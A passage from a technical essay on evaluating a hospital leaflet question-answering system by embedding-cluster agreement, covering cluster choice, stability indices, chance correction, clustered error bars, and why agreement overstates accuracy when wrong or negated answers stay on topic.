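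These results don't show that k-means always makes better clusters. For short texts, *LLMs Enable Bag-of-Texts Representations for Short-Text Clustering* reports minimal average differences between the two algorithms. But unassigned passages are a problem for cluster agreement, because a question from one has no source cluster. Dropping these questions may remove a third of the test. Software often gives all unassigned texts the same label, such as −1, so comparing labels without excluding that one will count an unassigned answer to one of these questions as an agreement.

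K-means is therefore the safer default for scoring. Before writing questions from the passages, the evaluator can still use HDBSCAN to find those that belong to no cluster. Xia and colleagues combined the two algorithms, using HDBSCAN to set the number of clusters and the starting centres, then k-means to assign every question to a cluster.

### The number of clusters

With a single cluster, every answer agrees with its source passage and A is 1, even if the system answers every question with the hospital's address. At the other extreme, if each of the 1,000 passages is its own cluster, an answer agrees only if it is closer to its source passage than to any of the other 999. A near copy of the passage will usually agree, but a correct answer in different words can easily be closer to a neighbouring passage.

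Between these extremes, A tends to fall as k rises. If an evaluator splits existing clusters into smaller ones, answers that disagreed before still disagree, and some that agreed no longer do. K-means computes new clusters for each k, so the fall may not be perfectly smooth. The evaluator can't use Q to choose k, because the lowest possible Q always falls as the number of centres grows and reaches zero when each passage has its own.

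It makes more sense to choose k based on the mistakes the score should detect. With 5 clusters, pessaries and catheters might share a cluster on devices, and advice about the wrong device would count as agreement. With 200, passages on cleaning a pessary and fitting one might fall in different clusters, and a good answer that mentions both could fail. The evaluator should fix k before seeing any scores, since anyone can raise A by lowering k. Publishing A for half and double the chosen k would also help.

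### Checking stability with the adjusted Rand index

K-means depends on random starting points, so the evaluator should run it with, say, ten random seeds and compare the results. Cluster numbers can't be compared directly, because cluster 3 in one run may be cluster 11 in another. The adjusted Rand index avoids this by looking at pairs of passages. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, write it as

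AR = 2(NT − PQ) / (N(P + Q) − 2PQ)

Here N is the number of possible pairs, P is the number that share a cluster in the first run, Q is the number that share one in the second, and T is the number that do so in both. (This Q is not the k-means objective.) Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

For example, suppose the first run groups six passages as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. There are 15 pairs, with P = 6, Q = 7 and T = 4, so AR = 36/111, or 0.32. Moving one passage has a large effect because the set is so small. The unadjusted Rand index, which is the share of pairs that are together in both runs or apart in both, is 0.67 here. It is of little use when there are many clusters, because most pairs are apart in both runs whatever the algorithm does. Two unrelated divisions of 1,000 passages into 20 equal clusters would have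 a Rand index of about 0.91.

The adjusted index has a weakness too. Warrens and van der Hoef show that large clusters dominate it, because a cluster's number of pairs grows roughly with the square of its size. The hospital's largest cluster has 250 passages and 31,125 pairs. Its smallest clusters each have 30 passages and 435 pairs, so k-means could break up one of them in every run and barely change the index. The evaluator should therefore also calculate, for each cluster, the share of its pairs that stay together in the other runs.

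The index has no standard pass mark, and Warrens and van der Hoef consider values that aren't close to 0 or 1 hard to interpret. The evaluator can measure how much the choice of seed affects the overall score by recalculating A for each seed. If A stays between 0.81 and 0.83 while the index is only 0.7, the overall score is steady, but the list of disagreements will change from run to run. A team that wants to review apparent errors should start with the answers that disagree under every seed.

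Clusters can be stable even when k is wrong. Von Luxburg gives the example of three groups, two of which are close together. With k = 2, k-means separates the distant group from the other two every time, so the result is perfectly stable but has the wrong number of clusters. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) illustrates the same failure. Instability also rises with k, even in data with no clusters, so comparing it directly across values of k favours small ones. Stability is therefore only weak evidence for a value of k, though very unstable clusters are a good reason to reject one.

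### Why a good silhouette score is not enough

Many people choose clusters by their silhouette score. For each passage, let a be its average distance to the other passages in its cluster, and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all passages. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means the clusters are compact and well separated.

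Xia and colleagues got their best silhouette score, 0.6, by compressing each embedding from 1,536 numbers to 2 and making 60 clusters. When they had a language model examine the clusters, they found that these settings had merged distinct legal topics. They chose 80 clusters and 190 numbers per embedding instead, although the silhouette score was only 0.369. They clustered users' questions rather than passages and relied on a model to judge quality, but clusters of leaflet passages could have the same problem.

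For instance, every leaflet might end with a similar paragraph on when to call the clinic. These paragraphs could form a compact, well-separated cluster with an excellent silhouette score. If a patient asked about bleeding with a pessary and got the warning signs for a catheter, the answer would still count as agreeing, because both passages are in the same cluster. To check for this, someone who knows the leaflets can list the subjects that must not be confused and see whether they are in different clusters. Reading ten passages from each of the 20 clusters should take no more than a few hours.

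### Assigning the answers

Once the clusters are fixed, the evaluator embeds each answer with the same model and scaling used for the passages and assigns it to the cluster with the nearest centre. An answer counts as agreeing if its source passage is in the same cluster.

The answers should not be included in the clustering, because they would move the centres and make one system's score depend on which other systems the evaluator tested with it. Von Luxburg describes assigning new points to the nearest centre as the natural rule for k-means. If the algorithm has no centres, the evaluator can train a classifier on the passages and use it to assign the answers to clusters, but von Luxburg notes, in the context of stability tests, that it isn't clear what bias this introduces.

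These five invented rows show what can happen:

| Question | Answer | Source cluster | Answer cluster | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often should I take out my pessary to clean it? | Once a week. Wash it with mild soap and warm water. | Pessary care | Pessary care | Yes |
| What should I do if I bleed while wearing my pessary? | Leave it in and wait for your next appointment. | Pessary care | Pessary care | Yes |
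| How long should I avoid lifting after prolapse surgery? | 14 days | Prolapse surgery | Recovery at home | No |
| How often should I empty my catheter bag? | Take it out once a week and wash it with mild soap. | Catheter care | Pessary care | No |
| What can I do if I leak urine after prolapse surgery? | Wait a little longer between toilet visits, do your pelvic-floor exercises, and tell the surgeon at your check-up. | Prolapse surgery | Bladder training | No |

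The score is right about the first and fourth answers. The second answer is wrong, and possibly dangerous, because the leaflet tells patients to call the clinic about any bleeding, but the score counts it as agreeing because it is about pessaries. If the third and fifth answers match the leaflets' advice, they are correct, but the score counts them against the system. How A relates to accuracy depends on how common these two kinds of scoring mistake are.

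Some evaluators may prefer to compare the source passage with the passage the system retrieved. This variant measures the search step and ignores the answer. If the system in the fourth row had fetched a catheter passage and then failed to use it, the result would count as an agreement. The variant is also more lenient if the system fetches five passages and any of them may match, so the evaluator has to decide in advance whether only the first counts.

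Recording both results helps locate faults. When the retrieved passage agrees and the answer doesn't, the fault is probably in how the system wrote the answer or how the evaluator embedded it. When neither agrees, the search is the first thing to check.

### Short answers, long answers and refusals

An answer such as "14 days" contains a length of time but no subject. The embedding model may therefore place it nearest the centre of whichever cluster mentions days and weeks most often, which for the hospital is recovery at home. As a result, a system that answers briefly can score worse than an equally accurate one that repeats the question.

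Embedding the question and answer together supplies the subject that the answer lacks. But the question came from the source passage and probably shares its vocabulary, so it pulls any answer towards the right cluster. "How long should I avoid lifting after prolapse surgery? I don't know" might well be nearest to the prolapse surgery cluster. Having a model rewrite the question and answer as one statement has the same drawback. An evaluator who includes the question also needs a question-only baseline, which is the agreement rate for the questions alone. Without that baseline, it is better to embed the answer alone and report answers of fewer than about five words separately.

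Refusals such as "I could not find this in the leaflets" have almost identical embeddings, so they tend to fall into one cluster. If that cluster is pessary care, which supplies a quarter of the hospital's questions, about a quarter of the refusals will count as agreements. The evaluator should therefore identify refusals before assigning clusters, count them as disagreements and report their number. The filtered questions all have answers in the leaflets, so a refusal is a failure, though a much less harmful one than bad medical advice. If 100 of the 2,000 replies had been refusals, with the same 1,640 agreements, the agreement rate would be 82% over all questions and 86% over those the system attempted.

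A long answer may cover several subjects but has only one embedding. If a reply covers surgery, exercises and bladder training, its embedding may be nearest to any of the three subjects or to a fourth. The evaluator can instead assign each sentence to a cluster and record the share that agrees. Accepting the answer if any sentence agrees would reward padding, because a reply with one sentence on each of the 20 subjects would nearly always pass.

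Length can distort comparisons under other scoring methods too. In *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chacón Sartori and García (2026) had a model judge choose between answers based on evidence selected in two different ways. On computer science questions, the judge chose the answer from their method in 57.4% of cases, but in only 50.0% when the two answers were within 200 characters of each other in length. Someone comparing two systems by cluster agreement could also check the result on answers of similar length.

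Answers on a specialised subject may also have very similar embeddings. Chacón Sartori and García found cosine similarities from 0.67 to 0.97 among the computer science answers, and from 0.53 to 1.00 in materials science. They suggest that the narrower range made embedding similarity less useful for distinguishing the computer science answers. When all the texts are close together, a small change in wording can move an answer across a cluster boundary. The evaluator can check for this by comparing each answer's distances to the nearest and second-nearest centres. If the two distances are almost equal for many answers, A depends heavily on near-ties.

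### Correcting for chance

Some agreements would occur even if the answers had nothing to do with the questions. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio explain the standard correction for chance agreement when two people sort the same items into categories. If both people, without looking at the items, put 95% of them in one category and 5% in another, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the items. An agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance.

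For cluster agreement, the source passages and the answers take the place of the two people. Let uⱼ be the share of questions whose source passage is in cluster j, and vⱼ the share of answers assigned to that cluster. The chance agreement is

C = Σⱼ uⱼ vⱼ

and the corrected score is

(A − C) / (1 − C)

C is the average agreement rate after shuffling the answers at random among the questions. The corrected score is therefore 0 for a system whose answers agree no more often than shuffled ones and 1 for a system whose answers all agree.

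The hospital's figures, also invented, are:

| Cluster | Passages | Questions | Answers assigned | Agreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessary care | 250 | 500 | 480 | 440 | 88% |
| Bladder training | 120 | 240 | 250 | 204 | 85% |
| Prolapse surgery | 80 | 160 | 160 | 128 | 80% |
| Catheter care | 60 | 120 | 90 | 66 | 55% |
| Recovery at home | 40 | 80 | 120 | 72 | 90% |
| 15 others together | 450 | 900 | 900 | 730 | 81% |
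| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,640 | 82% |

Pessary care has 25% of the questions and 24% of the answers, so it contributes 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 to C. Bladder training adds 0.015, and the next three rows add 0.0064, 0.0027 and 0.0024. Each of the 15 other clusters has 60 questions and 60 answers and adds 0.0009, or 0.0135 in all. The total is C = 0.10. Twenty equal clusters would have given 0.05, and most of the difference comes from the large pessary cluster. The corrected score is

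(0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.80

The correction makes scores with different numbers of clusters easier to compare, though not equivalent. An agreement rate of 0.90 with two equal clusters also gives a corrected score of 0.80, but with only two clusters, a system can confuse subjects that share a cluster without lowering its score. A corrected score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the answers are correct, because real errors are not random. A system that misreads a passage about pessaries will usually still write about pessaries. Artstein and Poesio similarly note that two people can agree because they share a prejudice, and both be wrong.

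The rows are at least as informative as the total. Catheter care is clearly the weak spot. If 30 of its 54 disagreements are answers in the pessary cluster, either the system is confusing the two devices or the embedding model is failing to separate the instructions for looking after them. Reading a dozen of those answers should show which. Recovery at home has the highest agreement rate, at 90%, but 48 of the 120 answers in that cluster are to questions from other clusters. A cluster that contains so many stray answers will also contain some wrong answers to its own questions, so the 90% may be too high.

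### Intervals when questions share a passage

Treating the 2,000 questions as independent gives A a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 2,000), or 0.0086, and a 95% interval from 80.3% to 83.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the hospital has two questions from each passage. If the software cut a passage badly or the search can't find it, both answers are likely to fail, so the second question adds less information than a question from a new passage would.

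Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for this situation. The word "clustered" here refers to groups of related questions, in this case those from the same passage, and not to the 20 embedding clusters. Let s be 1 for an agreement and 0 for a disagreement. Miller's formula takes the square of the ordinary standard error and adds

(1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − A)(sⱼ − A)

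where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same passage. The clustered standard error is the square root of the result. Pairs that succeed or fail together make it larger.

Let both questions agree for 730 of the hospital's passages, one for 180 and neither for 90, which makes 1,640 agreements. The standard error rises from 0.0086 to 0.0101, and the interval widens to between 80.0% and 84.0%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a shortcut called the design effect, the factor by which the squared standard error grows:

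1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. For the hospital, m = 2 and ρ = 0.39, so the factor is 1.39, and its 2,000 questions give about as much precision as 1,440 independent ones. With ten questions per passage and the same correlation, the factor would be 4.5. Writing more questions about the same passages therefore soon adds little precision.

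The effect can be large in real benchmarks. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one, as if the test had less than a ninth as many questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10.

Resampling by passage does the same job without a formula and works for the corrected score too:

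1. Draw 1,000 passages at random from the 1,000, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take both questions for each drawn passage, as many times as the passage appears, and recalculate A, C and the corrected score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the results, and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

*MisleadQA* (2026) uses this method with 489 groups of related items. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) applies it to whole source tables, keeping the questions about each table together.

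In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling by group widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but left the ranking of the models unchanged. *JudgeSense* (2026) also reports that resampling by group changed none of its conclusions. It describes an easy mistake in which a script did not use the field that recorded where items came from, so some intervals labelled as grouped by source were not grouped that way. To prevent this, each question has to keep its passage's identifier through all the filtering.

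Grouping mattered more in the comparisons by Chacón Sartori and García, who had 20 groups of 20 questions, with ten groups in each of two scientific fields. A binomial test, which treats the questions as independent, would have made all four of their main comparisons significant. Only one was significant after they accounted for the groups and for running four tests. They cite a recommended minimum of 20 to 30 groups for methods that account for grouping, and each field had only ten, so they added an exact test that uses all 1,024 ways of reversing the results of whole groups. It gave nearly the same answers.

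The right group to resample is sometimes larger than a single passage. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the choice of group depends on how the researcher sampled the data or designed the experiment. If the hospital had picked 30 leaflets at random from several hundred and used every passage in them, it would need to resample whole leaflets. Near-duplicates can also link questions from different passages. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found signs of such grouping in every benchmark it examined. If several leaflets contain the same paragraph, the evaluator should treat the copies as one passage when resampling.

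Intervals for single embedding clusters are much wider. Catheter care has 120 questions from 60 passages, and with the same correlation its 55% rate could be between about 45% and 65%, a range still well below the overall rate. One small cluster, with 60 questions and a rate of 81%, would have a margin of about 12 points either way, too wide to distinguish it from most other clusters. These margins are themselves rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formulas for fewer than a few hundred questions and offers a Bayesian model for questions that come in groups.

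To compare two systems, the evaluator should give both the same questions, use the same resampled passages for both, and record the difference in A for each resample. Miller shows that this gives a narrower interval than treating the two scores separately if the systems tend to do poorly on the same questions. All of these intervals assume fixed embedding clusters. If different k-means seeds move A between 0.79 and 0.85, an interval from 0.80 to 0.84 is too narrow, and the evaluator should publish the range across seeds beside it.

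## When cluster agreement indicates a correct answer

The hospital's agreement rate of 0.82 has an interval from 80% to 84%, but that only describes how precisely the evaluator measured agreement. To read agreement as a sign of correctness, the evaluator has to accept four premises:

1. The source passage answers the question.
2. A correct answer has an embedding close to the source passage's.
3. Wrong answers usually lie somewhere else.
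4. The borders between clusters separate the close answers from the distant ones.

Each premise fails for some questions, and two rates measure the effect. The true-agreement rate, s, is the share of correct answers that fall in the source passage's cluster. The false-agreement rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that do. Unanswerable questions and correct answers far from their source passages lower s, while wrong answers close to their source passages raise f. Badly placed cluster boundaries can do both.

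The first premise depends mostly on filtering, since models write some questions that their passages don't answer. A correct reply to such a question has to draw on another passage, which may be in another cluster. Suppose 10% of the hospital's questions are like this, and that correct answers to them agree half as often as other correct answers. These questions then lower s by about 5%, which is tolerable. The other three premises need more evidence.

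### The cluster hypothesis

The second premise is a version of the cluster hypothesis, which Jardine and van Rijsbergen proposed in search research in 1971. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Automatic Classification* states it as "closely associated documents tend to be relevant to the same requests". If one passage on cleaning a pessary helps answer a question, the passages clustered with it are probably relevant too.

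The chapter also describes a test of the hypothesis. For each request, the researcher computes the similarity of every pair of relevant documents, and of every pair with one relevant and one irrelevant document. If the hypothesis holds, the relevant pairs should be more similar than the mixed pairs, and the two distributions should separate when plotted.

Voorhees (1985), in *The Cluster Hypothesis Revisited*, pointed out that this test can mislead because there are far more mixed pairs than relevant ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents are relevant to a request. They form 190 relevant pairs and 19,600 mixed pairs. If 95 of the relevant pairs (50%) and 190 of the mixed pairs (about 1%) are very similar, the plot looks excellent. But each relevant document then has, on average, as many very similar irrelevant neighbours as relevant ones.

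Voorhees therefore looked at the neighbours directly. Her nearest-neighbour test takes each relevant document, finds the five documents most similar to it in the whole collection, and counts how many are relevant to the same request. She ran it on four collections:

| Collection | Documents | No relevant neighbour among the five | At most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MED (biomedicine) | 1,033 | 8% | 19% |
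| CACM (computer science) | 3,204 | 28% | 57% |
| CISI (documentation) | 1,460 | 38% | 68% |
| INSPEC (electrical engineering) | 12,684 | 46% | 70% |

She concluded that the hypothesis holds for MED, fails for CISI and holds to a limited extent for the other two. Even the INSPEC result is far better than chance, since five random documents would include a relevant one only about 1% of the time for a typical request. But whether the hypothesis holds depends on the collection, so an evaluator can't assume it for a new one.

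Voorhees compared documents by their weighted words. MacAvaney, Tonellotto and Macdonald (2022), in *Adaptive Re-Ranking with a Corpus Graph*, ran a similar test with neural embeddings on passages from the 2019 deep learning track of the Text Retrieval Conference. Assessors had graded these passages on a four-step scale from irrelevant to perfectly relevant. The nearest neighbour of a perfectly relevant passage was also perfectly relevant in 75% of cases and irrelevant in only 6%. Similarity based on keywords did almost as well, with 73% of nearest neighbours perfectly relevant.

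These figures are not comparable with Voorhees's, because MacAvaney and colleagues looked only at the single nearest neighbour, and only among passages that assessors had judged. In the full collection, the nearest neighbour of a relevant passage might well be unjudged. The result supports the hypothesis but does not show how often it would hold among all of a hospital's passages.

Relevant texts can also pass the nearest-neighbour test when they are spread across several clusters. Smucker and Allan (2009), in *A New Measure of the Cluster Hypothesis*, call the test a local measure and recommend adding a global one based on distances across the whole network of relevant documents. For example, advice on bleeding could appear in several distant clusters, with one pair of close passages in each. Every passage would pass the test, but an answer based on the "wrong" pair would count as a disagreement.

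All of this concerns documents, but cluster agreement needs answers to behave in the same way. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a family of error detectors that rely on this, assuming that a faithful output is semantically close to its sources. An experiment by Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025) in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* provides some support for the assumption. They measured how similar a model's answers were to the closest passage that assessors had judged relevant. Giving the model five relevant passages raised this similarity by an average of 12% on one set of queries and 15% on another, compared with answering from memory. Five irrelevant passages lowered it by about 1%.

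So answers do become more similar to the passages they are based on. But Tian and colleagues had no gold answers and measured quality by this similarity, so they could not check whether the more similar answers were correct.

### Relevant passages and correct answers

Relevance is a weaker requirement than correctness. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) traces the distinction to Cooper, who in 1971 separated topical relevance (whether a text is about the subject of a query) from utility (whether it helps the person who asked). A passage about cleaning pessaries is topically relevant to a question about how often to clean one, even if it doesn't give a frequency.

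Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a small language model answer questions from 50 retrieved passages. They scored each set of passages using several kinds of relevance label and compared the scores with the quality of the answers. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.007 to 0.216 with human labels for the Wikipedia articles that supported each answer, and 0.215 to 0.406 with labels for whether a passage contained the gold answer.

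The human labels probably did so badly partly because they were coarse. Every passage in a supporting article counted as relevant, even if it had nothing to do with the question. Cluster agreement is similarly coarse because it credits any answer that falls among the pessary passages. Salemi and Zamani's method, eRAG, gives the model one passage at a time and labels each passage by how well the model answers with it. Its tau was between 0.299 and 0.639, but it needs gold answers, which the hospital doesn't have.

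Their model had only 60 million parameters. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) repeats the comparison with six models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets. The correlation with the correctness of answers ranged from 0.236 to 0.752 for a standard search score and from −0.130 to 0.444 for eRAG's labels. These are Spearman correlations, which are usually larger than tau. The design also favoured a high correlation, because half of the passage sets contained nothing relevant, and an answer counted as correct only if its set contained a relevant passage.

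Another experiment in the same paper avoids that problem. The researchers used relevance labels to give each model the best five of 25 retrieved passages. A relevant passage was available for 87% of the questions, but the models answered only 72% to 78% correctly. Between 9% and 18% of the replies were wrong, and the rest were refusals.

Some of these errors probably come from passages that resemble the right one. With one relevant passage and four others, accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the four were highly distracting than when they were weakly distracting. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) reports many questions that a model answered incorrectly with retrieved passages but correctly with random ones. A distracting leaflet is likely to be on the right subject, and the wrong answer it produces is likely to be on that subject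 too.

In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) had GPT-4.1 check whether passages already labelled relevant contained evidence for an answer. It found evidence in 63.4% of these passages in a collection on scientific claims, 43.4% in one on the coronavirus and 18.6% in NFCorpus, a medical collection. These shares may be too low. In a separate sample, three model judges all rejected 14 passages, but one human annotator found evidence in 71% of them and another in 79%.

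Ghosh and colleagues also compared 11 search systems by the answers a model wrote from their results. The tau correlation between search score and answer quality was 0.236. When only passages with supporting evidence earned credit, it rose to 0.345 or 0.418, depending on the model judge. With so few topics, the increase could be chance. None of their 60 linear models predicted answer quality on a new topic better than guessing the average.

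A system can find every passage it needs and still lose the answer when it trims them. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, studied a system that could pass only 160 tokens, about 120 words, to the model. In 27% of the cases where the search had found all the right passages, the text of the gold answer was missing after trimming, although a minority of these cases were paraphrases. The average F1 was 0.61 when the answer text reached the model and 0.20 when it didn't. Comparing only the source and retrieved passages would miss this difference.

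### Wrong answers that stay close

The third premise holds for some errors and fails badly for others. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) used embeddings and two other similarity measures to score how far answers were from their source documents. It set a threshold that about 95% of the wrong answers exceeded, then counted how many faithful answers also exceeded it.

When the wrong answers were swapped in from other questions on the same broad topic, none of the faithful answers crossed the threshold. A system makes this kind of error when it fetches the wrong leaflet. The average distance was 0.11 for faithful answers and 0.49 for swapped ones. When ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, the averages were 0.302 for faithful answers and 0.332 for wrong ones, and every faithful answer crossed the threshold. On RAGTruth, a set of human-annotated responses from six models, 88% of faithful answers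 crossed it.

The similarity measures are at fault, since a model judge could detect many of the same errors. GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the ChatGPT errors and wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers. When its threshold was set to catch about as many errors, the distance score wrongly flagged roughly 78% of the faithful answers.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests whether models can accurately describe particular researchers. The average similarity to a reference biography was 0.88 for the 84,518 answers that a model judge accepted and 0.80 for the 43,831 that it rejected. The two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Wrong answers can score high because a model that invents a computer scientist's career still writes about computer science, and often about the right subfield.

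Neither study used clusters, so these figures are not values of f. But a cluster label contains less information than a distance, so if correct and incorrect answers are equally close to the source, clustering them is unlikely to separate them.

### What the cluster borders separate

Clusters can recover broad subjects well. In *MythoSemantic* (2026), which groups fragments of mythological and religious texts, HDBSCAN and a similar algorithm nearly reproduced the texts' traditions, with adjusted Rand indices of 0.90 to 0.98. K-means and other algorithms that need a fixed number of clusters reached only about 0.3 to 0.5, which the researchers attribute to an unsuitable number of clusters. If a hospital uses k-means, its clusters may therefore split subjects, which lowers s, or combine them, which raises f.

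Even clusters that separated subjects perfectly would leave most differences between texts inside the clusters. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) sorts descriptions of the economies of 363 American metropolitan areas into five clusters, and 90% of the variance in the embeddings is within clusters. Adding clusters reduces the differences within them only slowly. *ISBC* (2026) describes 127,600 texts by 16 yes-or-no features derived from their embeddings. With 32 clusters, knowing a text's cluster left an average of 58% of the uncertainty about each feature, and with 256 clusters it left 49%. The difference between "once a week" and "once a month" usually remains within a cluster.

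Cluster sizes set a rough floor for f. If wrong answers were unrelated to their questions, f would be about 0.10, the hospital's chance agreement C. Real wrong answers are much more closely related to their questions, so f should be higher.

### From the agreement rate to accuracy

Let p be the system's accuracy. Correct answers make up a share p of all answers, and a fraction s of them agree. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − p, and a fraction f of them agree. Adding the two kinds of agreement gives

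A = s p + f(1 − p)

and solving for accuracy gives

p = (A − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the hospital's system has s = 0.95 and f = 0.60. These values are invented, and in practice the evaluator would have to estimate them from a labelled sample. Then

p = (0.82 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.63

The agreement rate overstates accuracy by 19 points. The 2,000 answers divide as follows:

| | Agree | Disagree | Total |
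|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,194 | 63 | 1,257 |
| Wrong | 446 | 297 | 743 |
| Total | 1,640 | 360 | 2,000 |

Answers that agree are correct 73% of the time (1,194 out of 1,640), only 10 percentage points more often than answers picked at random. Answers that disagree are correct about 17% of the time. Cluster agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, while disagreement is fairly strong evidence that it is wrong. Checking only the 360 disagreements would be a good way to find errors, but it would miss 446 of the 743 wrong answers.

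With these values of s and f, the agreement rate A is too high until accuracy reaches about 92%, where the two kinds of scoring mistake cancel out. Above that, A is slightly too low, because it can never exceed 0.95.

The formula also explains why the chance-corrected score of 0.80 was still far from the true accuracy. The correction, (A − C) / (1 − C), is the same formula with s = 1 and f = C. It would give the true accuracy if every correct answer agreed and wrong answers agreed only as often as random ones.

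Dividing by s − f magnifies uncertainty. The interval for A was 4 points wide, but the interval for p is 12 points wide, from 0.57 to 0.69, even if s and f are known exactly. Errors in f matter more than this sampling error. With the same agreement rate, accuracy would be 0.71 if f were 0.50 and 0.48 if f were 0.70. The agreement rate depends less on accuracy as f approaches s, and not at all when the two are equal.

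### When the ranking reverses

A hospital that only wants to choose between two systems might hope to ignore s and f. Suppose a rival system answers 75% of the questions correctly, and also has s = 0.95, but its false-agreement rate is only 0.30. Its errors mostly come from fetching the wrong leaflet, so they tend to fall in other clusters. Its agreement rate is

A = 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.79

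The current system scores 0.82 with an accuracy of 0.63, so the hospital would keep the worse system. The current system gives 243 more wrong answers than its rival out of 2,000, but many of its wrong answers are about the right subject. If nothing else changed, the rival would score higher only if its f were above 0.43.

Ranking by agreement puts systems in the right order when s and f are the same for every system and s is greater than f. The difference between two agreement rates is then (s − f) times the difference in accuracy, so it is smaller but has the same sign. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.60 for both systems, their 12-point difference in accuracy would appear as about 4 points. Unequal values of s also distort the comparison. If a system's short answers lower its s from 0.95 to 0.85, its agreement rate at an accuracy of 0.63 is about 6 points lower.

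Ghosh and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared search systems. On the coronavirus collection, one system got 47.5% of its score from passages without supporting evidence, while another got only 13.6%. When these passages no longer counted, the ranking of the ten systems changed considerably, with a tau of 0.378 between the old and new rankings. On NFCorpus, the stricter rule removed 81.4% of the relevant labels, but it affected the systems more evenly, and tau was 0.733.

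Better systems may be especially likely to break the condition that f is equal. Improving the search removes errors caused by retrieving the wrong leaflet, but not those caused by misreading the right one. Sinha argues that better language models also make subtler mistakes. In a sample of 30 errors from each model, he found that 73% of GPT-3's involved invented facts, while 87% of ChatGPT's were slight rewordings or plausible inferences that were false. But GPT-3 was writing biographies and ChatGPT was answering questions, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. On RAGTruth, the distance score performed about equally badly for OpenAI's models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

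A higher f in the better system raises its score further, so it doesn't reverse the order by itself. But it can cause A to fall when that system is improved again. Suppose the hospital's developers correct 200 wrong answers outside the source cluster. About 190 of them now agree, so A rises from 82% to 91.5%. If they instead correct 200 wrong answers already in the source cluster, accuracy rises by the same 10 points, to 73%, but about 10 of the corrected answers now fall outside the cluster. A drops to 81.5%, and a developer who relied on it would discard the improvement.

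## Errors the score misses, and tests that reveal them

Advice that contradicts the leaflet can count as correct if it is about the right device, and a correct answer can count as wrong if it falls into another cluster. An evaluator can learn a lot about both errors without labels by altering the answers or the clusters and scoring again.

### Negated advice

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used software to negate the first sentence of each. One pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a close paraphrase. Eight of nine embedding models placed the original nearer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. Across the whole dataset, the original was closer to its negation than to the second sentence in about 23% of cases where people had rated the pair very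 similar, and in 52% of cases where they had rated it roughly similar.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that makes decisions based on cosine similarity. One tool, meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, missed all 56 such rewrites, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug". That pair had a similarity of 0.96, and the tool flagged only pairs below 0.60. At its default threshold, an answer grader in the LlamaIndex toolkit accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

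Some embeddings do contain some information about negation. Negating a sentence changes a word or two, while restating it changes most of the words. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and a full restatement only 6%. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept equally many of the original words, the two best models gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The model in the audited tool did about as well as guessing. The samples were small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording.

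Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, also found some sensitivity to negation. They tested whether models placed a translated sentence closer to its English original or to an altered version, in more than 275 languages. The models detected negation more easily than the other three alterations, which swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or replaced a word with a more general term. They also did about 16% worse on paragraphs with one altered sentence than on single sentences. A long answer with one reversed instruction is therefore a particularly hard case.

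Some researchers have tried to make embeddings more sensitive to negation. Cao gives more weight to the dimensions that reflect negation, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes retraining a model on examples written by a language model. But Cao points out that tasks such as grouping texts by topic need embeddings that give negation less weight. An embedding model that separated "call the clinic" from "do not call the clinic" might therefore cluster leaflets less well.

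### Changed numbers and names

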